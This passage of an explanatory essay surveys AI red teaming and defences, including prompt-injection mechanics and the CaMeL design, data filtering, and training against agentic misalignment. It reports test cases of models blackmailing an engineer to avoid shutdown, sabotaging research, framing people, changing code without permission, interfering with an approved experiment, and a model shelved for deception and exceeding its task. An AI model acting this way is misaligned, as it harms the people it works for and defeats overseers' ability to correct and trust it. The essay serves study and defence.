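The team aims to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Ordinary security teams have long worked this way because people make mistakes and a well-funded attacker can eventually break almost any system. Repeated rounds of red teaming and fixing raise the cost of an attack, and so can laws that punish attackers or require better defences. Fixes can create new problems, which is another reason to continue testing. Jailbreaking most models was still cheap when the team wrote this, so it was still far from its goal.

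The break-fix cycle also works on harms that nobody can define precisely. The team has tested how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or thinking about harming themselves. Whether a response helps depends on the person and the conversation, and the team is working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging responses. People can recognise a bad response, and developers can train the model to give a better one, even though no compiler could check for this.

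Bullwinkel and colleagues predict that prompt injections will become like the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, which defenders have largely contained but not eliminated. They credit that containment to layered defences and security-first design. Evidence from software gives some support to both sides. Mitigations have made many overflows harder to exploit, and safer languages, along with better tools, helped Android cut its memory-safety vulnerabilities.

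### AI red teaming as a branch of security testing

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should be a specialised branch of ordinary security testing. Attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI. Microsoft's team, for example, found that an AI video application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. A malicious video file could have given an attacker access to internal systems. Developers fixed this by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network, without changing the AI model.

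Specialists in the two fields tend to miss the problems that the other field looks for. Sinha and colleagues cite a review in which none of the 69 papers on ordinary red teaming described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teaming did, but none reported standard steps such as scanning the wider system for weaknesses.

Some researchers think AI is too different for this merger to work. They want separate organisations and reward programmes for reporting AI flaws, and they worry that established security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues agree that many AI flaws have no known fix, but point out that ordinary security has such flaws too. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, is generally considered unpatchable, and the internet routing protocol BGP is too widely used to replace. Defenders block the attacks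 they know about and add more layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI, and recording each unpatchable flaw as a class with individual attacks listed under it.

This position allows for design changes. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls, and they urge red teams to test design assumptions earlier in development. In 2025 they also saw a rare opportunity to standardise secure designs before insecure ones became too entrenched to replace. David C worries about missing that opportunity. Databases became central to many websites before most developers had protected them against SQL injection, and it took a decade of break-ins and data leaks for safer defaults to spread.

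## What changes to AI training and system design have achieved

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested several ways of preventing whole classes of AI failure. Some trained a model on failures that testers had found, which is close to patching. Others taught models the reasons behind their rules or removed dangerous material from the training data. Another group left the model's training unchanged and built software that stops it from acting on a stranger's instructions. This approach is the closest to a memory-safe language.

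### Training on the failures that testers found

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes chose to do serious harm in invented workplace scenarios. In one, an AI agent that reads a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down. It also finds evidence of the engineer's affair, which it can use for blackmail.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried the obvious response, which was to train on similar scenarios. Anthropic had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the harmful option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The model's average rate of harmful choices in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

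Anthropic also used dilemmas of this kind to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. But in situations unlike the training examples, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with newer methods. Training on the test also makes the test less useful, because a good score is no longer evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues still think this kind of training makes sense for narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak.

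Training against prompt injection has similar limits. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) states that models fine-tuned to resist it remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

### Teaching a model the reasons for a rule

Anthropic's researchers got much better results by changing what the examples contained. While Claude was writing its responses, they gave it extra instructions, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The resulting examples more often explained why the harmful option was wrong instead of ignoring it.

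They then tried examples that looked quite different from the tests. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice, so the AI has no harmful action to take or refuse.

| Training examples added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Harmful choices in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmful option not taken | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
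| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, using 1/28 as much text. Their quality mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

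Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause of the original failures. Most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. They think that when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. As evidence, they point out that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

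If this explanation is right, changing what the model expects of AIs should help even if the training includes no examples of the test. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good responses.

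This is closer to removing a cause than to patching, but it only made the behaviour less common. The researchers don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reasons help because a set of examples usually fits many different rules. The researchers trained two copies of a small model on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents attributing these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents attributing them to a liking for American things. After both stages, the first copy preferred affordable options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

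The researchers then applied the method to the workplace scenarios. They trained two pretrained models on documents explaining a specification of how an AI should think about being replaced. They then fine-tuned the models on simple conversations that followed the specification, and compared them with models that received only the fine-tuning.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
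|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations that include the model's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The advantage may shrink as developers add more data. With far more fine-tuning examples, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero without the documents, so the test was too easy to distinguish between the methods.

Li and colleagues also compared explanations with longer lists of rules. After training on five bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding detailed subrules cut this to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules cut it to 2%. Both additions improved behaviour overall.

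### Good behaviour that spreads to other subjects

Training can also improve behaviour in areas that the examples never mention. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues ran a large test of this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026. They wrote realistic conversations designed to bring out 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks, in 12 areas including health, law and engineering. These conversations replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data. A comparison model received the same amount of training on only the usual data.

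The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built separately, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three.

In a stricter experiment, the extra conversations were only about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. On one set of impossible programming tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is a perfect score.

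The improvement depended on what the training rewarded, not only on the conversations used. Rewarding the chosen traits significantly improved the model's results on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

The training also made the model harder to push into bad behaviour. A prompt telling it to give poor medical guidance lowered its average score on five health evaluations from 0.46 to 0.34, while the comparison model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.14. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt asking for careful guidance, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

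Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The model trained on good traits got worse at health questions but kept most of its good behaviour elsewhere. A model that had received no reinforcement learning got much worse in both areas. This is weaker evidence, because ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection.

Bug fixes do not spread this way, so training is more powerful than the comparison with patching suggests. It is also less predictable. Earlier studies found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways.

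### Failures in new scenarios

Claude Opus 4.5, the first Claude model that Anthropic trained with the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, never chose the harmful option in the company's original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures by running models from several companies in new fictional workplaces and reading the transcripts. They found models changing code without permission, helping a user hide financial misconduct and labelling data falsely to influence a later decision.

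One scenario gave the AI a reason to object to an experiment that its team had approved. The four versions of Claude Opus from 4.5 to 4.8 each interfered with the experiment in 2 to 13 of 20 runs, and each time they told the team what they had done. This is milder than blackmail, but the models still overrode the people they worked for.

These counts don't estimate how often such failures happen in real use, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for bad behaviour and adjusted this scenario while testing it on a few models, including Opus 4.5. Still, their findings suggest the new training greatly reduced the known failures without eliminating the broader class. A Rust programmer can be confident that the compiler will reject a use-after-free in safe code that nobody has thought to test, but Anthropic can't make a similar promise about how a model will behave in a scenario it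 has not tried. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of 0% is not a guarantee.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Training a model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the knowledge in place. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo existing protections. They therefore tried to keep a model from learning the dangerous material.

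They chose knowledge related to biological weapons and filtered the training data in two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a list. Over 90% of the documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks, so they stay.
2. A small AI classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which ones to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every pretraining document the word list had flagged, about 8% of the total. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

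The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and tested them on harmless questions that indicate whether a model knows about the dangerous subjects. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably decline.

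The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, more than ten times as much as earlier protections could withstand. One of those protections was circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models just as ignorant of the removed subjects.

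Someone with much more relevant text and computing power might overcome this resistance. The models had learned from 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as much text as the attack used, and each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. The models were also small by current standards, and the test measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well on the questions. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers note that a model with a search tool may give a person limited extra help in such cases, because they could use the same tool directly.

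The researchers also rewrote scientific documents to contain false information and added them to the filtered training data, expecting the models to become even more resistant. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and in many cases the models scored higher on questions about dangerous subjects.

Filtering also removes knowledge that has legitimate uses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their models on their own servers could give trusted users access to a separate database. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), as summarized by Anthropic, describes a newer method that keeps such knowledge in separate parts of the model that developers can switch on or off.

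Filtering is more thorough than fine-tuning in one respect, because a program checks every document before training. But the program doesn't check what the model later does. Filtering is more like removing a risky software feature than changing the programming language. Removing a browser's font reader eliminates the bugs in that reader but not bugs elsewhere. Filtering is suited to preventing failures that depend on specific knowledge, but it's much less clear which documents developers would have to remove to stop a model from deceiving people or obeying a prompt injection.

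### Keeping untrusted text from acting as instructions

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which protects AI agents against prompt injection without retraining the model. CaMeL builds on a 2023 idea by the programmer Simon Willison, who suggested using one model to plan and another to read untrusted text (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

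Suppose a user asks an agent to find an accountant's address in an email from Dana and send the accountant a budget. CaMeL would turn the request into a short program, roughly like this:

```python
email = find_email(sender="Dana", about="accountant")
address = ask_reader("What is the accountant's address?", email)
budget = open_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

1. A planning model writes the program. It sees the user's request but not Dana's email.
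2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools and can't give the planning model instructions.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction from an attacker to forward the whole inbox. The quarantined model may follow it, but the inbox still won't be forwarded, because the program has no line that does so. The model's answer can only fill in the address, much as a visitor's input can only fill in a value in a safe database query.

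The attacker could instead make the quarantined model return the attacker's own address. Separating the two models would not prevent this, because the program sends the budget to whatever address the quarantined model returns. CaMeL's labels deal with this case. If the policy allows only the user and the accountant to read the budget, the interpreter refuses to send it to anyone else.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a collection of tasks and attacks for testing agents, while keeping "comparable task performance". CaMeL does make agents less useful, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that this effect will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

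In the example, the check also blocks the legitimate request if nobody has listed the accountant as a permitted reader. A request to do whatever Dana's email says is harder to handle, because the planning model has to write the program without reading the email. Letting it read the email would bring back the original weakness.

Some attacks can still do harm without breaking the rules. The quarantined model could return a false date or a misleading summary, and the interpreter cannot detect the error. The protection also depends on people writing a sensible policy and on the interpreter having no serious bugs.

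Within these limits, CaMeL meets the conditions that made Rust successful better than any of the training methods do. But the guarantee comes from the interpreter, not the model, so the same model would be as easy to fool as before in an ordinary chatbot. Rust similarly stops many mistakes from reaching the finished program, but doesn't stop programmers from making them.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to several agents that work together, where one agent could pass an injected instruction on to another. Each agent treats what it receives through its tools as untrusted, so the instruction can't change what any of them does next. *CaMeLoT* adds formal rules about the order of actions, which software can check before the program runs.

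### Agents that lack this separation

Popular agents have been slow to adopt such designs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, which can use a person's files, email and other accounts. All four gave the model trusted instructions and untrusted text together. They also ran the code that controlled access to files with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-handling code could bypass the access controls.

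Some of these agents' safety rules are just sentences in the model's instructions, which later text can override. Pirch and colleagues argue that developers should treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user. Software outside the model would decide which files it may open and which messages it may send. They conclude that established methods from operating systems could reduce many of the weaknesses, but that some of the agents' abilities are insecure by design.

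Ordinary bugs also remain a problem. OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and had over 100 CVEs by the time of the study, five of them critical. Separating instructions from data would not prevent all of these, so developers would still have to find and fix bugs in the software around the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the role of testing

Developers judge a change in training by testing the resulting model. In September 2026, such tests led OpenAI to cancel its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back. The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations covering staying within its authorised limits and reporting what it had done, according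 to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

The decision shows that testing can keep a whole model from reaching the public, as well as supply examples for the next patch. It also shows a difference from memory safety. Each new version of a Rust program has to pass the same compiler checks as the last one, whereas a new AI model can be more capable but less honest than its predecessor, and developers may discover this only by testing it.

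Developers therefore need tests they have not used for training. Anthropic's researchers chose the blackmail scenarios for their experiments partly because these differed from the rest of the training data. Fixed tests also miss harms nobody has thought of yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues say red teams have to explore new risks as models gain abilities, such as whether a persuasive model could help automate scams.

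Even with a good test, someone has to decide what result is acceptable. This question rarely comes up with a compiler, which either accepts a program or rejects it, but when a model sometimes deceives people, someone has to choose how much deception is too much. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) supports OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.
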